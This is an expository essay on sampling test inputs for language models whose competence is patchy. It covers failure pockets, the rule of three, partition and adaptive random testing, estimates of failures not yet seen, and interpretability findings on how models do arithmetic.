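# Designing test samples for AI models whose competence is patchy

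## What patchy competence means, and what a random test sample can show

A large language model is a computer program that learned to answer text with text by training on an enormous body of writing. People use such models for many tasks, including arithmetic, programming and medical questions. They judge the models mostly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers. A model's score is the share it gets right. People may infer from a high score that the model would do about as well on other questions of the same kind. The same inference about a person is usually safe. Someone who has multiplied a hundred pairs of four-digit numbers correctly will very probably get the next pair right.

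With AI models the inference is shakier. In an example from The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, researchers at Apple took a school problem about a boy picking kiwis and added the irrelevant remark that five of the kiwis were a bit smaller than average. All the models they tested in 2025 did substantially worse on problems altered in this way than on the originals. Competence is patchy when success changes sharply between similar inputs, and smooth when it changes gradually with difficulty. A model with smooth competence might do well on five-digit sums, a little worse on ten-digit ones and badly on fifty-digit ones.

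The more common word for patchy is "jagged". It goes back to a 2023 study of management consultants, in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues described a "jagged technological frontier" between tasks that AI does easily and tasks that seem no harder but that it cannot do. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" on 25 July 2024, with the example of a model that could not tell whether 9.11 or 9.9 was bigger. Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the 2023 study, replied with a link to it, and Karpathy acknowledged that he might have come across it before (exchange reproduced in O'Toole, 2026, *Phrase*).

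### Inputs, distributions and failures

Software engineers had worked out most of the necessary vocabulary by the 1990s. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) starts from the input domain, the set of all inputs on which someone could test a program for a given task. If the task is to multiply two four-digit numbers and the wording of the question is fixed, the domain holds 9,000 × 9,000 inputs, or 81 million. A target distribution (software engineers call it an operational profile) assigns each input *t* in the domain a probability *Q(t)* of turning up. The probabilities may come from records of real use, or a tester may stipulate them, for instance by making every pair of numbers equally likely.

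Now label each input: φ(*t*) = 1 if the program fails on it and 0 if it succeeds. The failure rate is the probability of failure on an input drawn from the target distribution:

θ = Σ *Q(t)* φ(*t*), summed over the whole domain.

Frankl and colleagues assume a program that always gives the same result for the same input. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so φ(*t*) is better read as a probability between 0 and 1 for them. The sum is otherwise unchanged.

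An average score therefore always depends on some distribution, even when that distribution isn't written down. AI 800-3, a publication from the US standards institute NIST, makes a related distinction, as summarised by the trade outlet ExecutiveGov, between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on one fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, which is an estimate for the broader population of similar questions.

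A failure pocket is a small, describable group of inputs on which the model fails far more often than elsewhere. An invented example is all the multiplications in which both numbers end in 7. The closest equivalent in software is a failure region, the set of failing inputs that a single repair removes. In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a manual for suppliers of the European Space Agency, Strigini and Littlewood (1997) call the probability of landing in that region the "size" of the fault. A neural network seldom has one faulty line that a programmer can correct, so we identify a pocket by its description. A pocket's share of the inputs, *m*, is the total probability that the target distribution places on it, so the same pocket can have a tiny share in one use and a large share in another.

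Failures can also be systematic, recurring whenever someone runs the same input again, or random, appearing in some runs but not others. Strigini and Littlewood warn that these terms are slightly misleading, because even systematic failures reach the user unpredictably, since nobody knows which input will come next. Language models show both kinds. In the first phase of *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), which took three samples per prompt, several prompts failed every time and the majority never did. But *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) points out that a prompt that appears failure-free after a few runs may still have some probability of failing. A prompt that fails one run in ten will pass three in a row 73% of the time. Taking a majority vote over many runs removes most random failures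 and leaves the systematic ones. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) relies on this technique.

### Two models with the same score

Two hypothetical models, A and B, both score 99%. Model A has a 1% chance of failing on each input. Model B always fails on one group of inputs, which makes up 1% of the target distribution, and never fails on the rest.

Suppose each model is tested on 1,000 inputs drawn at random. Both models have a 1-in-100 chance of failing on each draw, so the number of failures has the same probability distribution for both, with an expected value of ten. The failure count alone therefore cannot distinguish the two models.

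In use they are very different. Suppose the user runs every question three times and takes the majority answer. Model A's failure rate drops from 1% to about 0.03%, since two of the three runs now have to fail on the same question, while Model B's stays at 1%. Or suppose 30% of a customer's questions fall inside B's bad group. That customer will still see A fail 1% of the time, but will find B wrong almost a third of the time. Strigini and Littlewood raised this difficulty about word processors and spreadsheets, pointing out that a tester can build a profile for the average user that perhaps matches no actual user. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) treats the gap between average quality and local reliability as an economic problem for anyone deciding whether to adopt such a tool (in that paper, "pockets" are the good regions and "holes" are the bad ones).

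The tester can tell A from B by examining their failures, not just their scores. If the tester reruns A's ten failures, nearly all of them will come out right, while B's will all fail again. Repeated failure does not establish a pocket, because a third model might fail systematically on inputs scattered without any pattern. The tester also has to find what the failing inputs have in common and then try others like them. A sample of 1,000 contains enough failures to do this with a pocket of 1%, but may not with a smaller one.

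### The chance of missing a pocket

Take a pocket with share *m*. One random test misses it with probability 1 − *m*. If the tests are independent, all *n* of them miss it with probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one lands inside is

1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ.

If a pocket holds one input in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 inputs has a 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, chance of including at least one input from it. So even if a model fails on every input in that pocket, the test would miss those failures more than nine times in ten.

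| Share of inputs in the pocket | Chance of a hit, 100 tests | Chance of a hit, 1,000 tests | Chance of a hit, 10,000 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 299,572 |

The chance that a random sample hits the pocket depends roughly on *mn*, the expected number of tests that fall in it. When *mn* is 1, the chance of at least one hit is about 63%, and *mn* must be 3 for the chance to reach 95%. Large pockets can therefore be caught with few tests. Strigini and Littlewood recall the synchronisation bug that delayed the first launch of the Space Shuttle. It had a more than 1 in 100 chance of occurring on each mission, so a modest amount of realistic random testing would very likely have exposed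 it.

These figures are, if anything, optimistic, because they assume that the model always fails inside the pocket. If it fails there only half the time, the chance of seeing a failure is the same as for a pocket half the size. A single failure also looks like a stray error, so a tester needs at least two from the same place to notice a pattern. For the 1-in-10,000 pocket, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 0.5% chance of including two or more failures.

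A model may also have many pockets. Suppose it has a hundred, each with a share of 1 in 10,000, and is otherwise perfect. Its failure rate is 1%, and a random sample of 1,000 will estimate that rate quite well, with about ten failures. But those failures will come from nine or ten pockets, mostly one from each, and the results will include no failures from the other ninety or so.

### What a clean result proves

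Sometimes there are no failures at all. Statisticians have a standard answer for this case, called the rule of three: if *n* independent tests produce no failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero complications on the strength of short series of operations. The derivation takes the formula for missing a pocket and runs it backwards. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Find the *p* at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

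(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very nearly −3. Eypasch and colleagues give the approximation for *n* above 30, but even at *n* = 20 it gives a bound of 15%, close to the exact 14%. For 1,000 tests with no failures, the bound is 0.3%. If the true failure rate were higher, 1,000 tests would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

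The same arithmetic applies to tests of AI safety. AdvBench is a public set of 520 harmful requests. If a model complies with none of them, the upper bound on its rate of harmful compliance is about 0.57%, provided that the requests count as independent draws from whatever population matters. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result should change our beliefs. Suppose the harm rate is either 1 in 1,000 or half that. The probability of seeing no harmful responses to 520 prompts is about 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower one, so this result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77. More frequent harms are easier to test for. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, 458 prompts without a harmful response shift the odds tenfold towards the lower rate. Kaur concludes that benchmarks are informative about common failures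 and nearly uninformative about very rare ones. This seems right, and it holds for wrong answers as much as for harmful ones.

The 3/*n* bound holds however the failures are arranged, because it depends only on each random draw having the same overall chance of failing. It therefore doesn't show where the failures are. A model that passes 1,000 randomly drawn tests could still have a 0.2% failure rate spread evenly across all inputs, or it could equally well be wrong every time on a pocket that makes up 0.2% of them.

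The bound also holds only for the distribution that supplied the tests. Suppose a pocket makes up 1 in 10,000 inputs in the test distribution, and 1,000 tests find no failures. If 5% of the inputs from some group of users fall in the pocket, that group will see a failure rate of at least 5%, about seventeen times the upper bound. The statistics are correct, but the bound was for a different population. Strigini and Littlewood note that a wrong profile can in theory make an estimate wrong by any amount, and that people tend to use new software in ways its designers did not foresee. They add that a small absolute error in the profile barely affects a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 but invalidates a claim of 1 in a million. AI benchmarks have a further weakness here, because people usually write or select the questions instead of drawing them at random from any population.

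### Estimating a rate and finding failures

Testers can use a sample to estimate how often a model fails, or to find failures so that someone can repair or avoid them. Frankl and colleagues call the first operational testing and the second debug testing. In operational testing, the tester draws inputs from the target distribution and sees which ones the model fails on, whereas in debug testing the tester picks inputs that seem likely to cause failures.

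They compare operational (random) testing with debug testing in a simple case. A program has one failure region, which a random test hits with probability *q* and a debug test with probability *d*. The first hit leads to the region's complete removal. After *T* tests, the expected remaining failure rate is *q*(1 − *q*)ᵀ under operational testing and *q*(1 − *d*)ᵀ under debug testing, so debug testing is better whenever *d* is greater than *q*. If the two kinds of test differ in cost, the better choice (for small probabilities) is the one with the higher hit probability multiplied by the number of tests the budget allows. Suppose *q* is 1 in 10,000, and a good hunch about where the region lies raises the chance per test to 1 in 100, but each debug test costs ten times as much to prepare. The money for 1,000 random tests then buys 100 debug tests. The random tests find the region with a probability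 of 9.5%, and the debug tests with a probability of 63%.

If the hunch is wrong, *d* may be zero and no number of tests will help, whereas random sampling always has some chance of hitting anything that occurs in use. Even when the hunch is right, the faults it leads to may matter little. Strigini and Littlewood cite an analysis of field data by Adams, who found that some 30% of the faults in the systems studied would each show up less than once in 5,000 years of operation. Frankl and colleagues show that a method that excels at finding such faults could leave the software less reliable than random testing would have. But they measure a fault's importance by its frequency alone, so their comparison understates the case for hunting where a rare failure would be very harmful.

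A sample built by hunting for failures cannot show how often a model fails in use unless the tester knows exactly how the sample was skewed and corrects for it. If half the tests come from a pocket where the model always fails, the model will score 50% or less, even though its true failure rate may be 1 in 10,000. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of that rate but will usually miss the small pocket.

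### The conjecture about heuristics

These calculations are not specific to AI. How much they matter for AI models depends on how the models' failures are distributed across inputs. One conjecture is that a model's ability at some task is a collection of heuristics rather than a single general procedure. Each heuristic would give or favour right answers only for inputs that match some pattern, like the rules researchers have found inside models doing arithmetic. The model would be right where enough of these rules apply. Where none applies, or where the wrong ones prevail, it would be wrong, probably on the whole group of inputs that share the pattern. Its failures would then form clusters with sharp boundaries. If many of these clusters are small, random samples of ordinary size will miss most of them, and the score will stay close to 100%.

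A model that relies on heuristics need not have small pockets of failure. Its rules might overlap so thickly that the remaining errors are scattered, with no pattern to describe. The gaps between the rules might be wide enough for a few hundred random tests to find. Or failures might gather among the longest numbers and the hardest cases, where any tester would look, and competence would be smooth. A model that follows a general procedure could still have failure regions, as ordinary software does. Supporting the conjecture therefore requires not only finding narrow rules inside a model but also showing that the gaps between them are small and have sharp edges.

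## Theory: when dividing up the inputs beats random sampling

If a model's failures cluster in small pockets, a tester might hope to find them with fewer tests by dividing up the inputs and testing every part than by sampling the whole domain at random. Software testers have argued about how much this helps since the late 1970s. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) cites one book from that time that recommended random testing for the final stage of a project and another that called it "probably the poorest" method. The testers had ordinary programs in mind, but their mathematics depends only on where the failing inputs lie, so much of it also applies to AI models.

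### Blocks, strips and points

A square can represent the input domain of a program that takes two numbers, with one point for each pair. In a block pattern, the failing inputs fill one compact patch of the square. In a strip pattern, they fill a long, narrow band, and in a point pattern, they are scattered as separate points.

A small error in a condition can make a program fail on a strip of inputs. If a programmer writes "x + y > 100" instead of "x + y > 110", the program takes the wrong branch for every pair of whole numbers with a sum from 101 to 110, and these pairs form a diagonal strip. White and Cohen analysed errors of this sort in 1980. In *Adaptive Random Testing* (2009), Chen, Kuo and colleagues review that work and several later studies, and conclude that many faults in numerical programs cause failures in contiguous regions. In 1993, for instance, Bishop found that virtually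 all the faults examined in control functions for nuclear reactors did so. The inputs in these studies were numbers, so it is clear which ones are next to each other.

### Why early comparisons found so little gain

Random testing draws *n* inputs from the whole domain. Partition testing divides the domain into strata, which do not overlap, and draws a fixed number *nᵢ* from each stratum *i*. If θ is the overall failure rate and θᵢ the failure rate within stratum *i*, the chance of finding at least one failure is

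random testing: 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ

partition testing: 1 − ∏(1 − θᵢ)^(*nᵢ*), multiplied over all the strata.

The product in the second line is the chance that every test in every stratum misses. To make the comparison fair, both methods get the same total number of tests. In this model, the tester draws each input independently and with replacement, and every input within a stratum is equally likely to be drawn.

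Duran and Ntafos ran simulations on this basis in 1984, with 25 or 50 strata and one test in each. Every stratum had a 2% chance of being almost entirely bad, with a failure rate above 98%, and otherwise had a failure rate below 5%. Partition testing and random testing performed about equally well, even though these conditions should have suited partition testing, since a single test in a bad stratum would almost certainly expose it. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, found this so counterintuitive that they repeated the simulations with many other settings. Partition testing always did better, but random testing was never less than 80% as effective. In the original case, 32 random tests were as good as 25 partition tests, so a tester who had trouble defining the strata could run a few more random tests instead.

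Suppose there are 50 strata of equal size, with one test in each, and an overall failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Partition testing does best when all the failures are in one stratum, which then has a failure rate of 5%. Even then, it has a 5% chance of finding a failure, compared with 4.9% for 50 random tests. The advantage becomes large only when the failures fill a whole stratum, which at this failure rate takes about 1,000 strata and 1,000 tests. Partition testing is then certain to find a failure, while random testing finds one about 63% of the time.

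Partition testing can also do worse than random testing. In another of Hamlet and Taylor's experiments, most of the strata were so small that random inputs would hardly ever reach them. When these hidden strata had a failure rate of 10%, partition testing found a failure 88% of the time. When their failure rate was 1 in 100,000, both methods had a 0.025% chance of finding one. When the hidden strata contained no failures, partition testing's chance fell to 0.005%, a fifth of random testing's, because most of its tests went to those strata.

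Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partition testing gains only by putting more tests where failures are likely. A few strata with failure rates far above the average help more than many neatly drawn ones. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998), from Bell Labs, however, defends partition testing as useful and argues that some earlier conclusions about its inefficiency are incorrect. Both sides could agree that much depends on how the tester draws the strata.

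### The one allocation that is never worse

Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, compared partition and random testing using algebra instead of simulations. They identified several conditions that favor partition testing, but most require the tester to know the failure rates of the strata in advance. The tester doesn't need to know these rates if all strata are the same size and get the same number of tests. In that case, partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure, wherever the failures are.

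Chen and Yu later removed the restriction that strata be the same size, which they seldom are. Their proportional sampling theorem covers proportional allocation, which gives each stratum a share of the tests equal to its share of the inputs. Under the model's assumptions, partition testing with this allocation is always at least as likely to find at least one failure as the same number of random tests. No other allocation guarantees this for every possible arrangement of failures.

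The reason is a familiar fact about averages. Let *wᵢ* be stratum *i*'s share of the inputs, so that it gets *nᵢ* = *wᵢn* tests. The chance that all the tests miss is then

∏(1 − θᵢ)^(*wᵢn*) = [∏(1 − θᵢ)^(*wᵢ*)]ⁿ.

The expression in square brackets is the weighted geometric mean of the success rates in the strata. Random testing finds no failure with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ, where 1 − θ is the weighted arithmetic mean of the same success rates. The geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean, and they are equal only when all the success rates are equal. Suppose a domain has two halves, with success rates of 100% and 80%. Two random tests both pass with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If one test is drawn from each half instead, both pass with probability 1 × 0.8, or 80%.

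Any other allocation is unsafe, roughly because it gives some stratum less than its share of the tests. If the program has only a few failing inputs, all in that stratum, random tests would land there more often than the planned ones.

Exact proportionality is often impossible, since a stratum cannot receive 1.7 tests. Chen, Tse and Yu describe a simple approximation that gives every stratum one test, then keeps adding tests to whichever stratum has the lowest ratio of tests to inputs. In simulations of several such approximations, about 99% of the allocations did better than random testing on average.

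Chan and colleagues tried the finest division, with as many equal strata as tests, on published programs with deliberately inserted errors. It improved on random sampling by about 7.5% on average and 27% at best. Ntafos objected in 1998 that proportional allocation forces a stronger method to imitate a weaker one. Chen, Tse and Yu answered that it still guarantees a test in every stratum, and that dividing the inputs well matters more than how the tests are allocated.

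For small pockets, Ntafos has the stronger argument. Under proportional allocation, the expected number of failing tests is *nθ*, the same as in random testing. The method only spreads the tests more evenly. The chance of at least one failure can't exceed the expected number of failures, so if *nθ* is 0.1, proportional allocation has at most a 10% chance of finding a failure, however the tester draws the strata, compared with 9.5% for random testing. Its advantage is greatest when *nθ* is about 1. A tester who wants a good chance of finding a pocket that random samples usually miss has to put more than a proportional share of the tests there.

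### Unequal allocation as a bet

Suppose a tester can run 100 tests of a model with an overall failure rate of 0.1%, and has divided the inputs into ten strata. Nine of the strata hold 1% of the inputs each, and the tenth holds the other 91%. If all the failures are in one small stratum, that stratum's failure rate is 10%, but if they are all in the large one, its rate is only about 0.11%.

| How the tester places 100 tests | Chance of finding a failure if all are in one small stratum | Chance if all are in the large stratum |
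|---|---|---|
| At random | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Proportionally: 1 in each small stratum, 91 in the large one | 10% | 9.5% |
| 5 in each small stratum, 55 in the large one | 41% | 5.9% |
| 10 in every stratum | 65% | 1.1% |

Ten tests per stratum are nearly seven times as likely to succeed as random testing if the failures are in a small stratum, but random testing is nearly nine times as likely to succeed if they are in the large one. If these are the only two possibilities, equal allocation has the better chance of success whenever the tester thinks it more than about 13% likely that the failures are in a small stratum. The nine small strata together hold 9% of the inputs, so the tester needs only a slight reason, beyond their size, to suspect them. Without one, if the location of the failures is chosen in proportion to stratum size, equal allocation would succeed about 7% of the time and proportional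 allocation nearly 10%.

Hamlet and Taylor proposed that testers act explicitly on their guesses about where the faults are. In what they called "suspicion testing", the tester concentrates on code written by the least experienced programmer, code changed late in the project, and code that makes a designer uneasy.

A bet of this kind makes a clean result weaker evidence. After 100 random tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%, by the rule of three. After ten clean tests in each stratum, the overall failure rate could still be about 24%, because the large stratum had only ten tests and its own rate could be as high as 26%. Proportional allocation avoids this problem because it catches failures at least as often as random testing, so a clean result justifies a bound at least as low.

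Hamlet and Taylor's title refers to this mistake of concluding that a program is reliable because a search for failures has stopped finding them. They calculate that a tester needs about 4.6 million successful tests from the target distribution to be 99% confident that a program fails less than once in a million runs, and a clever division into strata cannot make a few hundred tests enough. A later section covers allocations with a different purpose, which is to estimate a score precisely.

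### Spreading the tests out

A tester who doesn't know where a model is likely to fail can still use the fact that failures cluster. If one input passes, its neighbours probably pass too, so adaptive random testing runs the next test somewhere else. The original procedure, as Chen, Kuo and colleagues describe it, picks the first test at random. For each later test, it draws several random candidates, measures the distance from each to the nearest test already run, and keeps the candidate with the greatest distance. This spreads the tests more evenly than random sampling, which tends to leave gaps in some places and bunch tests together in others.

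On 12 numerical programs with inserted errors, this procedure mostly needed 30–50% fewer tests than random testing to reach the first failure. In three of the programs, where the failures followed the point pattern, the improvement was not statistically significant. Other researchers tried variations such as exclusion zones around past tests and regular lattices, but no variant improved on random testing by much more than half. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) covers 140 papers on the method.

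*An upper bound on software testing effectiveness* (Chen and Merkel, 2008) shows that a tester who knows the size, shape and orientation of a failure region, but not its location, can at most halve the expected number of tests needed to find the first failure, compared with random testing with replacement. This assumes that the tester knows the failures form one contiguous region, and that the region is equally likely to be anywhere. The result extends to several contiguous regions.

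The factor of a half comes from searching without repetition. Suppose the failure region occupies 1 in 1,000 inputs and has a shape that tiles the domain. The best strategy is a grid of 1,000 tests, spaced so that exactly one will hit the region wherever it lies. Running them in any order takes about 500 tests on average to find the region, whereas random testing takes 1,000. A failure region of 1 in 10,000 would still need about 5,000 tests. A larger saving requires information about where the failures are.

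Adaptive random testing saves at most half the tests, and that figure excludes the computation needed to choose them. With ten candidates per test, choosing 10,000 tests one after another requires about 500 million distance calculations. Arcuri and Briand raised this objection in *Adaptive Random Testing: An Illusion of Effectiveness?* (2011). On a well-known small program that classifies triangles, random testing found failures within milliseconds, while adaptive random testing took prohibitively long. Even with the same number of tests, adaptive random testing was only slightly more likely than random testing to find a failure. They concluded that the method is of little use in most situations.

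### When careful selection costs too much

In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) account for the time it takes to select tests. They assume that the input domain divides into parts where either every input reveals the same error or none reveals any. A random test takes one unit of time. A systematic tester always picks an input from an untried part, which is the best possible selection, but the analysis this requires makes each test take *c* units of time.

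With 100 equal parts and *c* = 2, random testing leads at first, because early random tests rarely repeat a part. After 80 units of time it has reached parts that hold 55% of the domain, and systematic testing has reached 40%. The two draw level at 80% of the domain, after 160 units, and from there systematic testing is ahead. For a general domain, Böhme and Paul show that systematic testing can be the faster way to cover a share *x* of the inputs only if

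*c* < 1/(*ex* − *ex*²), approximately, where *e* is 2.718.

For *x* = 90% the limit is about 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic one must take less than 41. This is an upper bound, and in Böhme and Paul's simulations systematic tests usually had to be a good deal faster. The exception was a domain with a few huge parts and a great many tiny ones, where systematic tests could take much longer. Patchy competence might well look like that, since random tests take longest to reach the tiny parts. Böhme and Paul also tested a hybrid strategy that starts with random tests and switches to systematic ones once those are expected to find more per unit of time. It performed about as well as the better of the two methods, or outperformed both.

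### Estimating the failures not yet seen

Random tests also let the tester estimate how much they have missed. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed the approach from ecologists, who catch some of the insects in a forest and estimate how common the uncaught species are. In testing, the "species" can be types of failure, and the tester estimates the probability that the next test will reveal a new type. The Good–Turing estimate of that probability is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests, *n*.

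If 1,000 tests reveal eight types of failure, five of them only once, the estimated total probability of the unseen types is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. The formula works because a type with probability *p* appears exactly once in *n* tests with probability *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing this over all types gives the expected number of types seen once, and dividing by *n* gives the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. That is the expected total probability of the types still unseen after *n* − 1 tests, which is almost the same as after *n*.

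In a random sample of 1,000 inputs to the earlier model, which has a hundred pockets of 1 in 10,000 each, about nine pockets will on average appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the failure rate from unseen pockets is therefore about 0.9%. The true rate is also about 0.9%, almost all of the model's 1% failure rate. If the sample's ten or so failures had all come from a single pocket, the estimate would have been zero. So sorting the failures behind a score into types can indicate whether a tester has found the pockets that cause most of the model's failures.

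However, someone has to sort the failures into types, and the estimate depends on how finely they do it. Ten unrelated slips would look like ten types, each seen once. The estimate is also zero when there are no failures, so the tester has to use the rule of three instead. Böhme avoids this by counting every distinct behaviour of the program as a type, such as each path through its code, so that types accumulate before anything goes wrong. In a test on six open-source programs, which took more than eight months of computing time in all, the estimates were reasonably accurate, even though the testing tool did not draw its inputs independently.

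### What carries over to language models

Much of this theory still holds when a language model's output varies. If each input has a probability of failing, θᵢ becomes the average of those probabilities over the stratum, and both detection formulas remain valid for independently drawn tests. The argument from the two means also holds, so proportional allocation keeps its advantage. But one passed test can no longer establish that every input in its stratum will pass. Böhme and Paul's comparison assumes that it can, and that errors are deterministic.

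The lack of an obvious distance between inputs is a more serious problem, because whether failures cluster depends on how the tester describes the inputs. The invented model that fails whenever both of two four-digit numbers end in 7 is an example. On the square of all pairs, its failures are isolated points, ten steps apart in each direction. They follow the point pattern, and spreading tests evenly by numerical distance would bring no benefit. If each pair is instead described by the last digit of each number, the 81 million inputs fall into 100 equal strata and the failures fill exactly one of them. One test in each stratum is certain to find a failure, while 100 random tests would find one 63% of the time.

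Chen, Kuo and colleagues suggest that the distance between two inputs should reflect how likely they are to fail together. For non-numeric inputs, they propose that the tester list the categories that should affect a program's behaviour, such as the colour, shape and size of an object it has to recognise, and count the categories in which two inputs differ. Barus, Chen and colleagues pursue the same aim in *A Cost-Effective Random Testing Method for Programs with Non-Numeric Inputs*. For arithmetic word problems, the categories might be the operation, the number of digits and the presence of an irrelevant remark. (Covering arrays, discussed later, combine such categories systematically.) The approach depends on the assumption that inputs in the same categories trigger similar computations. Programmers can often check this against the code, but with a language model it is a guess unless someone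 has examined the model's internal workings.

Language models also take much longer to test than small programs, so careful selection is easier to justify. Arcuri and Briand's triangle program runs so fast that any time spent choosing the next test is wasted. Running a large language model on a hard question takes far longer than calculating a few thousand distances, and the test takes longer still if a person has to check the answer. But Chen and Merkel's limit still applies, so a tester who wants to do much better than random sampling needs some idea of where the model fails.

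## Evidence from inside models: arithmetic by overlapping rules

Such an idea can come from looking inside the model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability trace which parts of a trained network produce a given output. They often study arithmetic because every problem has a known answer and they can compare the model's method with the ones taught in school. The main evidence for the conjecture about heuristics comes from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), which concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large set of narrow rules that only work in combination.

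### The neurons that matter

Nikankin and colleagues studied four openly available language models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. These models read and write text in units called tokens, and in the Llama3 models every whole number up to about 1,000 is a single token. Each problem was two numbers from 0 to 300 joined by one of the four basic operations and followed by an equals sign. The researchers used only problems with single-token answers, so the model had to give the whole answer in one step, with no written working.

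The model passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and thousands of neurons, which become more or less active depending on the input. At the end, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and the highest-scoring token becomes the answer.

To find the parts that do arithmetic, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the model on "226 − 68 =" but replaced the activity of one component with its activity on an unrelated problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If 158 then became less probable, or 38 more probable, that component mattered. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation to the position of the equals sign, where neurons in the second half of the network build up the answer. When the researchers replaced the activity of all other components with its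 average, the model kept 96% of its performance. About 200 neurons in each layer of that second half, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough to do the arithmetic.

Most of these neurons respond to a pattern a person can recognise. The table lists examples from addition and subtraction and shows where each applies on the square of all pairs.

| Kind of rule | Example | Pairs of numbers it covers |
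|---|---|---|
| Range of one number | The first number is between 0 and 50 | A straight band |
| Range of the answer | The answer is between 150 and 180 | A diagonal strip |
| Remainder | The first number leaves 2 when divided by 5 | Evenly spaced straight lines |
| Digit pattern | The answer has a 5 in the tens place | Evenly spaced diagonal strips |
| Identical numbers | Both numbers are the same | The main diagonal |

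To decide whether a neuron follows a rule, Nikankin and colleagues listed all the problems that fit the rule. They then listed the same number of problems on which the neuron was most active, or did most to raise the score of the right answer, and counted the neuron as following the rule if the two lists overlapped by at least 60%. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation follow some rule. But a neuron can meet the standard and still miss up to 40% of the problems that fit its rule.

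### How 226 − 68 becomes 158

One neuron in Llama3-8B is strongly active on subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. These include 158, but also 151 and 177, so other neurons have to narrow the choice.

Suppose two more rules apply, one favouring answers between 130 and 160 and the other favouring answers that end in 8. If each rule adds one point, 158 gets three points and fourteen other numbers get two, so 158 wins narrowly. If the neuron for answers ending in 8 stays inactive, 158 ties with ten other numbers. In the real model, many more neurons contribute, and by unequal amounts.

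Nikankin and colleagues tested this account by switching neurons off. In one experiment, they removed all the neurons for one rule at a time and compared 100 problems that fit the rule with 100 that did not. Accuracy on the problems that fit fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and for most rules it fell less on the others. In a second experiment, they took each problem separately and removed the neurons that most closely follow the rules it fits. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons for rules the problem does not fit. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer chosen this way brought accuracy close to zero.

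The first experiment matters more for testing. After losing a whole rule, the model still solved about two-thirds of the problems that fit it, because other rules also contributed to the right answers. So a missing rule would not usually create a group of problems that the model nearly always gets wrong.

### Why the wrong answers are wrong

Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B solved with 50 that it did not. On average, the failed problems fit the rules of more neurons, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the model failed because it lacked rules that fit. But the total amount by which these neurons raised the score of the right answer was slightly lower for the failed problems. The researchers concluded that the model usually fails because its rules support the right answer too weakly.

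This evidence is thin because it rests on a slight difference between two averages from a hundred problems. It also covers only the support for the right answer, and even when that support is strong, the model can still give a wrong answer that has more.

If the conclusion is right, however, it is evidence against the picture of clean holes between rules. Each neuron misses some of the problems it should cover, and the missed problems differ from neuron to neuron. The model fails on problems that enough neurons miss, and those problems may have no short description. Its failures could then be systematic but hard to predict from any single rule. Enough neurons might miss a whole group of similar problems to form a pocket of failures, but Nikankin and colleagues do not report where on the square the failures lie.

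Llama3-8B solved 97% of the additions, 96% of the subtractions, 92% of the divisions and 84% of the multiplications, while Pythia-6.9B solved only 4% of the subtractions. Even for Llama3-8B's additions, a random sample of 100 problems has a 95% chance of including at least one failure. These models rely on narrow rules, but they fail too often to be examples of models with near-perfect scores and a small, hidden pocket of failures.

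### Dials, digits and general procedures

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a rival account of three models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. In this account, each model represents a number as a position on a straight scale and on four dials, which go round once every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers respectively. On a dial with period *T*, the number *a* sits at the angle 2π*a*/*T*, and adding *b* turns the dial by 2π*b*/*T*. For 36 + 59, the dial with period 10 starts at 6 and moves nine places to 5, while the dial with period 100 ends at 95. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) had already reported similar periodic components in a version of GPT-2 with extra training on addition.

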